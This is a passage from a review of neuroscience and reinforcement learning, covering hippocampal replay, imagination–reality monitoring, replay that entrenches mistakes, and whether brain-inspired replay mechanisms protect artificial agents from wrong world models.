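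Animals seem to have filters of this kind. Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar cite experiments in which fruit flies formed long-term memories of a smell and its outcome after repeated pairings but not after a single one. The two theories disagree about false information that an animal encounters often. Sun and colleagues predict that it should enter the neocortex less than rare but reliable information, whereas in Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar's theory, repetition lets information through the filter. If replays count as repetitions, replaying a false route could even help it enter long-term memory.

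Hippocampal memories may not be an independent check either. *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation* proposes that the brain compresses memories of events using its general knowledge, so the memories share the biases of that knowledge. If the neocortex has encoded an error, it would then learn from memories that partly reflect the same error.

### Which limits have the best evidence?

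Correction by experience has the strongest support, although it works only in places the animal visits and only if it survives what happens there. Replayed routes changed to fit new barriers, and rats soon gave up on locked doors. Arbitration between planning and habit has the next strongest support. Several imaging studies found signals consistent with it, and disrupting the prefrontal cortex shifted the balance between the two, but none of these studies tested people who were confident in a wrong map.

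Selective consolidation ranks third. In flies, repetition can control what enters long-term memory, but the idea that mammals stop the transfer to protect their predictions is still a theory. Limited simulation ranks last. Researchers have measured the length of replays and sweeps in detail, but only argument supports the claim that limiting them protects the animal.

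## How does the brain tell simulated events from real ones?

To avoid learning from constructed routes as though they had happened, the brain would have to track which events came from the senses and which it generated itself. Psychologists call this reality monitoring, and in the main experiments on it, people imagine simple pictures.

### Why imagination borrows from perception

Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, argue that imagination is easy to confuse with reality for the same reason that it is useful. Someone who wonders whether a couch will fit through a doorway can imagine turning it. The answer is reliable only because the mental image draws on what the person's perceptual system has learned about how objects look as they move. But the person still needs to know that they only imagined moving the couch.

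Brain imaging and recordings from single cells suggest that people reuse their perceptual systems when they imagine. A brain with a separate system for imagining would never confuse imagined events with real ones, but that system would have to duplicate everything the perceptual system had learned, and it would be used only for simulation. Copying only the present scene would require less duplication but wouldn't work. Dijkstra and colleagues compare it to photographing the screen of a video game, which records the state of the game but doesn't give the camera the rules it would need to produce the next frame.

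The brain then needs some cue to whether the activity comes from a real event or a simulated one. A lack of detail could be one such cue if people imagined only rough spatial layouts, but some simulations need fine detail. After food poisoning, for example, it helps to avoid other foods that look or taste similar, so the simulation has to include appearance and taste. People may also picture the couch's colour when judging whether it fits, even though the colour is irrelevant.

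The brain could also use deliberate control as a cue, but this isn't decisive either, because images sometimes come to mind uninvited and people also exert control over real perception when they pay attention to something. Dijkstra and colleagues conclude that the brain must weigh several cues and adjust to the task, perhaps using prefrontal circuits that also judge whether a faint signal is real or just noise. They reach this conclusion by ruling out the simpler options, and they leave open how the brain would set the weights.

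### A threshold for reality

In 1910 the psychologist Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects on a wall while a hidden projector showed faint pictures of the same objects. All of them mistook the pictures for their own mental images. Later researchers had difficulty repeating this result, possibly because participants who learn that real pictures may appear start looking for them.

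Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, avoided the problem by giving each person only one critical trial. Online participants imagined tilted stripes while watching flickering noise. On the tenth trial, faint real stripes gradually appeared, either at the imagined tilt or perpendicular to it. Participants rated how vivid their imagery had been, and only then learned that they had to say whether the stripes were real.

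The researchers compared three accounts. In simplified form, X is the strength of the signal from the screen and V is the strength of the imagined signal. A person answers "real" if the deciding signal exceeds a threshold.

| Account | Deciding signal | Effect of imagining the same stripes |
|---|---|---|
| The brain keeps the signals separate | X | None |
| The brain discounts what it meant to imagine | X − V | Fewer "real" answers |
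| The brain mixes the signals | X + V | More "real" answers, and more vivid imagery when people give them |

The results from 272 people fitted the third account. When the tilts matched, 41% of people judged the stripes real, compared with 25% when the tilts differed. In the matching group, people who answered "real" also rated their imagery as more vivid than the others did (3.12 against 2.16 out of 5).

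Suppose the threshold is 2.5, the imagined stripes have a strength of 2 and the real ones have a strength of 1. Ignoring noise, matching stripes have a combined strength of 3 and seem real. The strengths of perpendicular stripes don't combine, so neither set crosses the threshold. Someone whose imagined stripes reached 2.6 would report stripes on an empty screen.

In a second experiment, nothing appeared on the last trial, but some people still reported stripes. The researchers kept recruiting until 40 usable participants had done so, which took a final sample of 339. As in the first experiment, the people who reported stripes gave higher vividness ratings than those who did not (2.80 against 2.29), and this time they could not have been rating a real picture by mistake.

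However, among people shown matching stripes, those who wrongly called them imagined had reported *more* vivid imagery on the earlier trials. If everyone used the same threshold, stronger imagery should have made them more likely to answer "real", so people with vivid imagery may use a higher one. Dijkstra and Fleming also suspect that context changes the threshold, since Perky's participants had little reason in 1910 to expect a moving or projected picture.

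The brain probably also uses cues other than vividness. *Imagery*, a 2026 paper, notes that people can vividly imagine impossible objects. It counts plausibility and controllability as part of a signal's strength.

### Signals in the brain

Dijkstra and Fleming also reanalysed brain scans of 35 people who had rated either how vividly they imagined a picture or how clearly they saw a briefly flashed one. Both ratings varied with activity in the pre-supplementary motor area, the anterior insula and the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. A classifier trained on one kind of rating predicted the other with 52 to 53% accuracy, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. The imagery task did not ask anyone to decide whether a picture was real, so these scans concern the strength of the experience, not how the brain judges whether it is real.

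In 2025, Dijkstra and a larger team scanned people's brains while they made that judgement. According to Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality*, participants imagined stripes sloping left or right while looking at static, and said whether any stripes were on the screen. Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a visual region near the temples, predicted whether they would judge the stripes real, even when they had only imagined them. The researchers think that this region adds up imagined and perceived signals, and that the anterior insula compares the total with a threshold.

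Nakamura and Lau (2025), in *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence*, summarise the result as showing that the judgement "depends on" signals in the fusiform gyrus. Brain scans can't establish this, because they only show that the two are correlated. Dijkstra's team plans to stimulate the region and see whether things then seem more or less real, which would be a much better test. Dijkstra, Morales and Peters contrast two competing theories, one in which the brain has a dedicated reality signal and another in which vividness is the main cue.

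### Confidence does not catch the error

*Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality* (Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming, 2024) tested whether people notice that they are unsure when imagination has misled them, first with 102 people and then with another 111. Participants looked for faint stripes while imagining the same stripes, perpendicular ones or nothing, and rated their confidence after each answer.

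When people imagined the same stripes they were trying to detect, they were more likely to report seeing them but no better at telling stripes from noise. The effect was small. Someone with average scores in the second experiment would report seeing stripes about 74% of the time instead of 70% when they were present, and about 13% of the time instead of 11% when they were absent.

When people imagined the same stripes, the level of evidence they required for high confidence shifted along with the level they required for a sighting. If they had known that imagining the stripes biased them, they would have been less confident in these sightings. In the second experiment, they were slightly more confident in them. The first experiment's raw confidence ratings were inconclusive, but the fitted model showed the same shift in both experiments.

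Afterwards, participants in the second experiment correctly said that imagining the same stripes had made them more likely to report seeing stripes. But their estimates of the effect's size were not reliably related to its actual size for them (a correlation of 0.12). They understood the bias in general but did not correct for it on individual trials.

### A discriminator in the brain?

A generative adversarial network learns to produce realistic data, such as images, by setting two neural networks against each other. A generator produces samples, and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. The discriminator learns from its mistakes, while the generator learns to cause more of them. For a given sample x, the best possible discriminator would estimate

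probability that x is real = p_real(x) / [p_real(x) + p_gen(x)]

Here p_real(x) is how often a sample like x occurs in real data, and p_gen(x) is how often the generator produces one. If a scene is four times as common in the real data as in the generator's output, the estimate is 0.8.

In *The Generative Adversarial Brain*, Gershman (2019) proposes that the brain learns in this way, with sensory regions as the generator and part of the prefrontal cortex as the discriminator. He calls the discussion "rampantly speculative". In support, he cites studies in which the anterior prefrontal cortex was active when people judged whether they had seen or imagined an object, and less active in people with schizophrenia. *Is it inside my head?* (Fivel, Lavandier and colleagues, 2026) reports a behavioural study in which 23 patients with schizophrenia were less accurate than 24 other people at recognising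 which words they had only imagined hearing. These results are evidence that the brain checks whether events were real or imagined, but not that this check trains a generator.

The formula also implies that if the generator matches reality perfectly, the estimate is 0.5 for every event and the discriminator does no better than chance. An animal needs accurate simulations to plan well, but the more accurate they became, the less useful this kind of discriminator would be for identifying their source. The animal would need another cue, such as whether its eyes were open.

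Deperrois, Petrovici and colleagues (2022), in *Learning cortical representations through perturbed and adversarial dreaming*, built a working model of a related idea. Their network cycles through three phases:

1. While awake, it compresses images into a code, stores the code in a simple "hippocampus" and learns to rebuild the image. Its discriminator learns to label the activity as external.
2. In non-REM sleep, it replays one stored code at a time, generates the image with patches missing, and learns to recover the original code.
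3. In REM sleep, it blends two stored codes with random noise and generates a new image. The discriminator learns to label this activity as internal, while the generator changes its connections in the opposite direction so as to fool it.

A simple classifier could then correctly name an image's category from the code for about 59% of photographs of objects and 79% of house numbers. Without the REM phase, the network learned more slowly and ended up with worse codes. Without the non-REM phase, it performed poorly on partly hidden images.

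The REM phase helped about as much with noise alone as with the blend, so its benefit did not depend on memories. The dreams were realistic only in their visual texture. Deperrois and colleagues give the example of a flying dog, which could look right in every detail. A discriminator of this kind would accept a replay that passes through the false door, as would a person labelling rollouts for realism.

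There is no direct evidence that the brain contains an adversarial discriminator, and proposals differ on what would serve as one. Deperrois and colleagues assign the role to the sensory cortex's feedforward connections, while Benjamin and Kording (2023), in *A role for cortical interneurons as adversarial discriminators*, suggest a type of locally connected neuron. Both models predict that the same activity should change certain connections in one direction during waking and in the opposite direction during dreaming, which researchers could measure. Benjamin and Kording also found that the method scales poorly. Earlier work of this type had used networks of at most tens of thousands of units, far fewer than the neurons in the sensory cortex.

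### From imagined stripes to replay

The people in these experiments were awake, imagined pictures on purpose, and could report what they saw. A rat's replay lasts a fraction of a second, often occurs during sleep, and may not involve any experience resembling imagery. Any link between human imagery and rat replay is an inference.

Replay's high speed and the absence of the theta rhythm could help the brain distinguish it from real experience, but not every internally generated sequence has these features. A brain region could also receive these cues without using them to give less weight to what it learns from simulated events.

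They would not distinguish a stored route from an invented one either, because the brain generates both internally. *Defining imagination* reports that in people, the anterior hippocampus and medial prefrontal cortex are more active for imagined events than for remembered ones, while regions that process context are more active for remembered events. The brain might be able to use this difference to tell the two apart, but the difference alone doesn't show that it does.

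### A correct label on a wrong simulation

Even perfect reality monitoring would identify only where an event came from. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea separately require a simulation to be accurate about what would happen. A rat's brain could register that a run through the false door was only a replay and still raise the value of going there. The rat could also have a genuine memory of the door standing open that is now out of date.

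An artificial agent's program already records which data are simulated, but this doesn't stop the agent from learning to exploit errors in the simulation. Ha and Schmidhuber's agent, for example, trained entirely in simulated games and learned a strategy that depended on the simulated monsters never firing.

The label also lets a learner keep simulated events out of its record of the world. Suppose an animal has found a door open three times and locked once, so it expects the door to open 75% of the time. It then simulates 16 more visits at those odds and mistakes them for real ones. Its estimate is still 75%, but the animal is now more certain of it without any new evidence, because it counts 20 visits instead of four. If the door is locked on the next real visit, the estimate falls to 71% rather than 60%.

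A label also lets a learner give simulated events less weight. In the five-place maze, ten simulated right turns raised the estimate for an arm that no longer held food from 0.5 to more than 0.999. If simulated backups used a learning rate of 0.05 instead of 0.5, the estimate would reach only 0.70, and one real visit at the normal rate would cut it to 0.35. But 100 simulated turns at the lower rate would still raise the estimate from 0.5 to 0.997. The lower rate would also slow learning from accurate simulations, because they carry the same label as inaccurate ones.

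## When does replay reinforce a mistake?

Replay can entrench a mistake if it strengthens behaviour that keeps the animal from discovering the mistake. Antonov and Dayan simulated this in a maze modelled on Tolman's, where three corridors of different lengths lead to a common stem with a reward at the end. Their agent, which ordered its replay by gain and need, learned that a barrier blocked a short corridor, and it kept using the longest corridor after the barrier was gone.

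### A shortcut that stays closed in the model

During the agent's first 2,000 moves, a barrier blocked the top of the central corridor and only the longest corridor led to the reward. The agent explored the whole maze, ran into the barrier and recorded it in its world model. After every move, it could replay any update whose estimated benefit exceeded a threshold. Its stored values also faded a little with each move, so there were always values for replay to restore.

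The researchers then removed the barrier without any signal and let the agent make another 2,000 moves. It could discover the opening only by trying to cross from below, and in ten runs it kept favouring the long route. The agent's model still contained the barrier, so updating the shortcut had no estimated benefit, while updating the long route restored values that had faded. Ordinary Dyna-Q failed in the same way in Sutton's shortcut experiment. Forgetting without replay might have helped, because the stored values would have drifted closer together and the agent would have moved more randomly, so it might have found the opening by chance.

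Sutton's exploration bonus would eventually send the agent back to the barrier, but Antonov and Dayan object that it makes the agent explore too much. The bonus grows for every action the agent has not tried lately, including walking into walls that never move. They also object that the bonus does not depend on how useful the information would be. A gap that would save one step gets the same bonus as a gap that would save twenty, if the agent last checked them at the same time.

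### Planning with beliefs instead of facts

Their remedy is to let the agent include what it might learn in its planning. They introduce it with a choice between two arms of a gambling machine, each of which pays either 1 or nothing. The agent knows that one arm pays 51% of the time. It knows nothing about the other, so it treats every payoff rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which gives an expected rate of 50%.

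An agent with a single pull should take the known arm. With two pulls, it can use the first to learn. If the uncertain arm pays, Bayes' rule raises its expected rate to two-thirds, and the agent should pull it again. If it doesn't pay, the expected rate falls to one-third, and the agent should switch to the known arm. The expected totals are

known arm twice: 0.51 + 0.51 = 1.02

uncertain arm first: 0.50 + ½ × 0.667 + ½ × 0.51 ≈ 1.09

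The uncertain arm is the better first choice even though it is slightly worse on average. This advantage disappears if the agent treats the 50% as known, because it would then learn nothing from one result. The original theory of gain and need makes this simplification.

Antonov and Dayan therefore redefine gain and need over belief states. In the maze, a belief state combines the agent's location with the probability it assigns to the barrier being there. Trying to cross can lead to two new belief states, in which the agent is either on the far side and knows the way is open, or still below and knows the way is shut. Gain now includes the benefit of what the agent would learn, and need measures how likely the agent is to reach each belief state.

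Need depends on the agent's current habits, which causes a problem. If the agent never expects to visit the barrier, need there is zero and no update there will ever have priority. The researchers avoid this by making the agent choose somewhat randomly, so every place has some chance of being visited. They also limit how many steps of future learning the agent considers, since the number of possible beliefs soon becomes unmanageable.

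In their maze simulation, Antonov and Dayan gave the agent a belief equivalent to a 78% chance that the barrier was gone. Replay began at the barrier and ran backwards to the agent's position, raising the value of each step, and the agent's new policy was to go and check the barrier. They predict the same pattern in rats that are unsure about a barrier, with reverse replay from the uncertain spot followed by a trip to it.

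The theory also offers one possible explanation of the cued-arm result in Ólafsdóttir and colleagues' experiment. When the simulated rat's model included some chance of getting past the see-through barrier, the rat replayed the arm with food and not the other one. The match is encouraging, but the modelers chose that uncertainty already knowing the experimental result.

The same choice limits the remedy. The agent explored because the researchers had made it unsure whether the barrier was still there. An agent certain of the barrier would expect to learn nothing by checking, and would miss the shortcut as the earlier agent did. Someone who finds a road closed for repairs should become less sure over the following weeks that it is still closed. The theory can represent such doubts, whether they come from forgetting or from knowing that things change, but it assumes that the brain tracks them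 well.

### A bonus that outlives its reason

Exploration sometimes fails. In another simulation, the agent followed its new policy to the barrier and found it still in place. The agent then lowered the value of crossing to zero, but the squares leading there kept their high values from earlier replay. Further one-step replay made the agent more likely to enter a neighbouring square whose value still included the old bonus.

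For example, suppose the discount factor is 0.9, and the square just below the barrier is worth 4 if the agent has to turn back and take the long route. While the agent still treated the barrier as possibly open, replay raised the value of going up from the square below that one to 7. After the collision, replay updates the move back down to that lower square using the outdated value, so the move appears to be worth 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 instead of 4.

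Replay could next correct the neighbour, but going up from there would still appear to be worth 0.9 × 6.3, or about 5.7. The long route is worth about 4.4 from that square, so the update would not change the agent's choice and would have no gain. The inflated value would stay because the first update, which looked useful by itself, removed the reason for making the next one.

Antonov and Dayan solve this by letting the agent evaluate a sequence of updates at once. The benefit of a sequence is the sum of the benefits of its steps, each calculated after the earlier updates have been made. With this method, the information that the barrier was closed spread all the way back to the start, and the agent dropped its plan to explore. Ordinary reverse replay is enough to spread the information that the barrier is open, because each backward step improves the agent's choices.

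Nobody knows whether the brain evaluates sequences this way. The agent has to compare a very large number of candidate sequences, and the researchers set the maximum sequence length to the distance between the start and the barrier. A simpler mechanism may produce part of the effect. In *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays*, Bono, Zannone and colleagues (2023) modelled connections between CA3 and CA1 that learn which places usually follow which. At walking speed, the network corrects each prediction using the stored prediction for the next place. At replay speed, it uses the same rule to learn from the whole sequence. A similar rule for values would rely less on a neighbour's outdated estimate, but this network learns about places, not the value of actions.

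Even without sequence replay, inflated values are temporary, because the agent keeps walking towards the barrier and each wasted trip corrects them a little more.

### Why false pessimism lasts longer

Agents tend to try options they overrate and discover the mistake, but they tend to avoid options they underrate, so they get no evidence that they were wrong. Meacham and Bergstrom (2016), in *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience*, calculated how large this asymmetry can be, using the example of a fox that comes across a series of burrows.

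Each burrow contains either a rabbit, which gives the fox a reward of 1, or a badger, which gives it a reward of −1. The fox can find out which only by digging. A quarter of the burrows contain badgers in a good environment, and three-quarters do in a bad one. The two environments are initially equally likely. At each step, the fox has a 5% chance of dying from causes unrelated to the burrows.

Every badger triples the odds that the environment is bad, and every rabbit divides them by three. After one badger, the fox should be 75% sure that the environment is bad, but digging again is still worthwhile because a rabbit would be informative. Once badgers outnumber rabbits by two, the fox should be 90% sure, and the best policy is to stop digging, after which it learns nothing more about burrows.

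After 20 burrows, 11.1% of foxes in the good environment wrongly believed it was probably bad, while only 0.2% of those in the bad environment wrongly believed it was probably good. The larger figure matches the chance that badgers will ever lead by two in a good environment, which is (1/3)², or one in nine.

These foxes follow the best possible learning rule, which already accounts for the value of exploration. A more optimistic rule would help some of the unlucky ones, but the population as a whole would do worse. So planning over beliefs, as Antonov and Dayan propose, can reduce false pessimism without eliminating it. In the model, however, the environment never changes. If it did, old encounters with badgers should count for less over time, and a fox that had given up should eventually dig again.

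Replay could leave the fox worse off if reality monitoring failed. If the fox replayed its encounter with each of the two badgers once and counted the replays as new encounters, its confidence that the environment was bad would rise from 90% to 99%.

A poor memory may also bias replay towards poor moves, which teaches the learner to avoid them. The learner that Antonov and colleagues fitted to people's choices mostly replayed such moves, partly because it gradually forgot its world model. This helped in the simulations of most people, but if such a learner is wrong about which moves are poor, replay makes it less likely to discover the mistake.

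Rats show something like the fox's problem. In Duvelle and colleagues' experiment, after the researchers unlocked doors that had been locked, the rats still pushed on them less. Ormond and colleagues mention that in pilot experiments for their maze with shocks, rats resisted switching to a new safe arm unless the researchers first forced them to enter it. Neither observation shows that replay maintained the avoidance.

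### When to reward uncertainty and when to penalise it

The exploration bonus uses an estimate of the agent's uncertainty to raise the value of uncertain actions. Agents such as MOPO, which learn from recordings alone, use the same kind of estimate to lower the value of those actions.

The bonus is reasonable if the agent can try the action, survive the result and use what it learns. In the two-armed example, one more pull was enough to make the uncertain arm the better choice. An agent that trains on a fixed set of recordings can't make that pull. If its policy also stays fixed afterwards, the bonus would reward it for information it can never use.

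That argument only justifies removing the bonus. The reason to add a penalty is the risk of model exploitation. Without real trials to expose the model's errors, a high estimate based on little data is probably an overestimate, so it makes sense to lower it.

Animals can usually learn from the result of an action, which favours optimism, but some mistakes are fatal. A rat risks little by checking whether a corridor has reopened, but it should be more cautious about checking whether a snake has left its hole, however much it would learn. The harm from false pessimism also depends on the alternatives. Meacham and Bergstrom's fox can eat mice and berries, so if it avoids good burrows it catches fewer rabbits but doesn't starve.

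### Replaying the way to a shock

Wu and colleagues (2017) provide the clearest measurement of replay before avoidance. According to *The content of hippocampal “replay”*, rats first explored a straight track and then received two mild shocks at one end. Back on the track, they ran towards that end, stopped short of the shock zone and turned round. In the pause just before they turned, replay traced the path into the zone.

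The review interprets this as memory retrieval that predicts an outcome, perhaps together with activity in the amygdala, a region involved in fear. If so, replay informs the rat's choice but doesn't dictate it, since the rat turns back instead of following the replayed path. But the rat's memory of the shock might cause both the replay and the turn, without the replay causing the turn.

Diekmann and Cheng show in a simulation that replay could also strengthen the avoidance. Their agent received one shock and then generated twenty replays of ten steps each, and replay into the shock zone helped it learn to stay away. This is useful while the danger lasts, but if the shocks stopped, replay could keep renewing the animal's fear of a place it no longer visits.

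Researchers could test this by giving rats a shock at one end of a track, switching the shocks off, and disrupting only the replays that enter the shock zone. Gridchyn and colleagues have already disrupted sleep replay of one environment while sparing another. If replay maintains the avoidance, these rats should return to the end where they were shocked sooner than rats with other replays disrupted. An early return could also mean that the disruption had weakened the memory of the shock, so the experiment would need a separate test of whether the rats still recognised the place.

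Fear can also outlast the hippocampal memory in which it began. *Learning, sleep replay and consolidation of contextual fear memories* presents a neural network model and reviews experiments in which rats learned to fear a place. The hippocampal cells needed to recall the fear became silent within about two weeks, while cells in the medial prefrontal cortex took over. The cortical cells depend on continued input from the hippocampus to strengthen, and ripples during rest may support this process. If so, replay could help make an outdated fear permanent, but the model is a theory of how that happens, not a measurement of replay.

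### From threat replay to anxiety and rumination

These results suggest a theory of anxiety in which a person replays a threat, avoids it more, and so never learns that it has passed. Rumination, or returning repeatedly to the same distressing thoughts, might similarly strengthen a negative expectation without adding evidence. Meacham and Bergstrom explain how avoidance can preserve a false belief, such as that of people who decide early on that they can't sing, but their model doesn't include replay. Wu and colleagues measured replay, but in healthy rats avoiding a place where they really had received shocks.

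Brain imaging of worry and rumination does not close this gap. *Worry and rumination elicit similar neural representations* (Puccetti, Stamatis and colleagues, 2024) reports from functional MRI that the two produce similar patterns of brain activity. The patterns could be similar because both involve repetitive negative thought, whether or not the hippocampus is replaying anything. A person can also ruminate for hours, whereas a typical replay lasts a fraction of a second. A direct test would measure replay of a particular threat in anxious people and check whether it predicts later avoidance of something harmless.

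### Weaker replay in schizophrenia

Schizophrenia is the psychiatric condition with the most direct evidence on human replay. In *Impaired neural replay of inferred relationships in schizophrenia*, Nour, Liu and colleagues (2021) used magnetoencephalography to record brain activity in 28 patients and 27 people without the condition. Participants saw eight pictures in scrambled order and used a rule they had learned earlier to sort them into two sequences of four. The patients took longer to work out the order, but by the last quiz before a five-minute rest, the two groups' scores did not differ reliably (93% and 98% on questions about order).

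During the rest, the comparison group replayed the inferred sequences forwards, with 40 to 60 milliseconds between pictures. The patients showed no reliable replay at any speed. The change in replay from before to after learning also differed between the groups, even when the researchers left out patients taking antipsychotic drugs that block dopamine receptors. Poorer decoding is unlikely to explain the difference, because the decoder identified pictures equally well in both groups (about 37% correct, compared with 12.5% by chance). Patients who learned the order more efficiently tended to show stronger replay, although the correlation was modest (0.39).

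The patients also had a larger burst of ripple-frequency activity when possible replays began, as do some mice with genetic changes linked to schizophrenia. More ripple activity therefore does not necessarily mean more orderly replay.

Nour and colleagues used TDLM, the method that Kern and colleagues later found could miss replays unless they occurred more than once a second. The patients showed no reliable signal, but they may still have replayed the sequences, only less often or with less regular timing. The difference between the groups is stronger evidence, but it needs to be replicated in new patients. *Trajectories through semantic spaces in schizophrenia and the relationship to ripple bursts* relates patients' use of word meanings to replay and ripples, but its measures come from the same 2021 recordings. Nour, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Reduced coupling between offline neural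 replay events and default mode network activation*, report that replay in schizophrenia is less closely tied to activity in the default mode network, a set of regions that are active at rest.

None of this shows that replay strengthens false beliefs. The pictures were neutral, the patients learned the correct order, and their replay of it was weak. *The shallow cognitive map hypothesis* goes further, proposing that replay in schizophrenia wrongly joins parts of separate sequences and so contributes to disorganised thought. It acknowledges that the recordings show impaired replay, not disorganised replay. Nour and colleagues looked for replay of the misleading order in which the pictures had appeared on the screen and found none in either group. They could have missed other wrong combinations, because their method tests only for sequences that researchers specify in advance. Replay might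 also be disorganised while people are still working out the order, rather than during the rest that follows.

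## Would the brain's mechanisms protect artificial agents?

Researchers have built several agents with memory and simulation mechanisms modelled on replay. These agents often learn faster or forget less than ordinary ones, but that does not show that a wrong world model would harm them less. Testing this would require comparing the return an agent expects from its model with the return it gets in the real environment, which the experiments on these agents have not done.

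### Practising for future tasks

Someone walking to a coffee shop in a new neighbourhood may notice a grocery store on the way. In *Preemptive Solving of Future Problems*, Carvalho, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2025) propose that people later simulate going to the store from points along that walk, so they already know the way when they need groceries. Their algorithm, Multitask Preplay, replays part of a stored trip, picks another goal that was within reach, simulates up to 20 steps towards it and updates the stored values for both goals. A Dyna agent with the same simulation budget uses all of it on the goal it was already pursuing.

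The researchers compared Multitask Preplay with 100 people in a maze game. Participants practised fetching some objects and then had to fetch a different one nearby, after a shortcut opened. The shortcut reduced the trip from 61 steps to 55, but people still followed their practised route on 63% of trials. Multitask Preplay fetched the object in 98% of attempts and kept to the practised route in 99.5%. A planner that searched the altered maze for the shortest path never reused the old route. Preplay let the agent complete a new task, but its stored values kept it on a longer path after the maze changed.

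In Craftax, a two-dimensional game based on *Minecraft*, Multitask Preplay scored best in 10,000 new worlds, while Dyna levelled off at a lower score after the same number of training steps. This test measured generalisation but could not have revealed model exploitation, because both agents simulated with a perfect copy of the game.

An agent can overrate an action even when its simulator is perfect. Suppose it overrates a turn towards the grocery store but keeps going for coffee. It never takes the turn, so it never discovers the mistake. When Multitask Preplay learns about other goals from real trips, it therefore adds a penalty:

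penalty = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a, g′) − Q(s, a_taken, g′)

Here g′ is the other goal and a_taken is the action the agent took. With two actions, each with an estimated value of 1, the penalty is 0.69. If the estimate for the untried action rises to 5, the penalty grows to about 4.0, and training pushes that estimate back down.

This kind of pessimism comes from offline reinforcement learning, not neuroscience. Unlike a penalty for disagreement within an ensemble, it can lower an inflated value even if every network agrees on it. But it would do little about a door that someone locked after the agent had often gone through it, because the agent has taken that action many times.

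### Keeping old experience

Alyahya, Al Siyabi and colleagues (2026), in *ARROW*, draw on the theory that the hippocampus trains the neocortex through replay. Their agent, ARROW, is a version of Dreamer 3 with a different memory. Dreamer 3 keeps only its latest experience, so its world model soon stops training on old environments. ARROW uses the same amount of space, but fills half with its latest 262,000 observations and half with a random sample of everything it has experienced.

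The researchers trained both agents on six Atari games, one after another. For each game, they scored random play as 0 and an agent trained only on that game as 1. Between the end of training on a game and the end of the series, ARROW's score on that game fell by an average of 0.115, and Dreamer 3's fell by 2.263. Dreamer 3 could lose more than 1 because it had learned some games better than the single-game agent. At the end, ARROW averaged 0.553 across the games and Dreamer 3 averaged −0.029, about the same as random play.

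ARROW's memory also had drawbacks. Dreamer 3 learned new Atari games faster and had a higher final average on a series of variants of one game, CoinRun (0.847 against ARROW's 0.672). Alyahya and colleagues measured forgetting, learning speed and score, but did not compare predicted returns with actual ones.

A better memory should help when the world model has forgotten how an old environment works, but it could do harm when the environment has changed. Suppose an agent found a door open on 90% of all its visits, but locked on every recent one. ARROW trains equally on its recent and long-term memories, so about 45% of its training examples would still show the door opening. Another method, proposed by Ali Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues in 2023, deletes stored experience from near the places the agent has just observed. This would remove the outdated examples only after the agent returned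 to the door.

Curious Replay, also from 2023, made a Dreamer agent train more often on experience that its world model predicted badly or had rarely trained on. This should correct errors faster once the agent has encountered them. Like ARROW, it can only choose among events the agent has already experienced.

### Choosing between planning and habit

*Model-Based and Model-Free Replay Mechanisms for Reinforcement Learning in Neurorobotics* (Massi, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2022) compared replay of stored experience with simulation from a learned model. A simulated wheeled robot divided a circular arena into 36 places and learned where each of its eight moves usually led. It then had to find a reward, which moved after 25 trials. One version of the robot had no replay, one replayed stored moves backwards, one replayed them in random order, and one used prioritised sweeping with the learned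 model.

Every kind of replay helped the robot find the reward sooner, both at the start and after the reward moved. When the robot's moves had uncertain results, the robot with model-based replay adapted fastest. But just before the reward moved, the robot without replay was taking shorter paths than the others because it had explored more in the early trials. In the arena with uncertain moves, model-based replay had strengthened a longer route that the robot found early on. This resembles how replay can entrench a mistake, but the problem was too little exploration, and the researchers did not trace it to an error in the model.

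Massi and colleagues also tested a robot with both a planner and a habit system. A controller chose between them at each step by giving each a score:

expertise = −(H + κC)

H measures how uncertain the system is about which available move to make, C is its computing time, and κ is the weight given to time. The system with the higher score is more likely to take control. After the reward moved in a new maze, the robot that divided a limited budget between planning and replay eventually gained reward faster than the other versions. By the end, the version with unlimited planning and no habit system had used about twice as much computing as the others. The study therefore supports arbitration as a way to learn well without excessive computing.

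It may not protect against a wrong model, because the score is better for a more decisive system. Suppose a planner gives a 93% probability to a move towards the false door and 1% to each of seven others, so its H is about 0.56 bits. A habit system that rates all eight moves equally has an H of 3 bits. If their computing times are equal, the controller will favour the planner. In Lee and colleagues' model of human choice, by contrast, a planner loses influence when its predictions are wrong.

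*IMWM* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2026) combines a world model with an "intuition model", which learns from demonstrations which actions tend to lead from one image to another. The intuition model provides a starting point for the search and helps score the options. This raised the success rate from 66.2% to 94.7% in a task where the agent moves a cube, and from 87.7% to 99.2% in a task with two rooms.

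A "reliability gate" sets how much the agent relies on the intuition model by checking whether that model rates a demonstrated action clearly above random ones. If it does not, the agent plans with the world model alone. The gate therefore protects against a poor intuition model but cannot detect a wrong world model.

The same study shows that weak search can make a planner fail even when its world model is accurate. With the environment's true dynamics in place of the learned model and the same search budget, the planner succeeded in only 76.8% of cube episodes. In 127 of its 139 failures, none of the options it considered at either recorded planning step would have reached the goal.

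### The nearest counterparts

The table matches each proposed limit in animals with the closest method in artificial agents.

| Limit in animals | Nearest artificial method | Evidence in animals | Evidence in agents | Still untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction by experience | Updating the model with new real data, as in WoVR | Replay went around new barriers, and rats gave up on locked doors | WoVR did better than a rerun without the update, but other settings differed | Whether correction can keep up with a policy that is exploiting the error |
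| Short simulations | Short branches from real states, as in MBPO | Measurements of length, but not of protection | Short branches and an ensemble together prevented exploitation in MBPO's tasks | Errors right beside a real state |
| Weak search | Few options, or options close to demonstrated behaviour | An argument only | Gao and colleagues measured success, not exploitation | Whether weak search avoids more errors than good routes |
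| Arbitration | The robot's controller and the reliability gate | Brain signals track reliability, and disrupting the prefrontal cortex shifts the balance | Better reward or success, with no measure of exploitation | A planner that is confident and wrong |
| Source labels | Separate records of real and simulated data | People partly confuse imagined and real pictures | Ha and Schmidhuber's agent exploited its model although all its training games were known to be simulated | Giving simulated lessons less weight |
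| Selective consolidation | ARROW's long-term memory, though it keeps a random sample | Repetition controls some long-term memories in flies | Less forgetting, with no measure of exploitation | A filter that keeps false lessons out of the policy |

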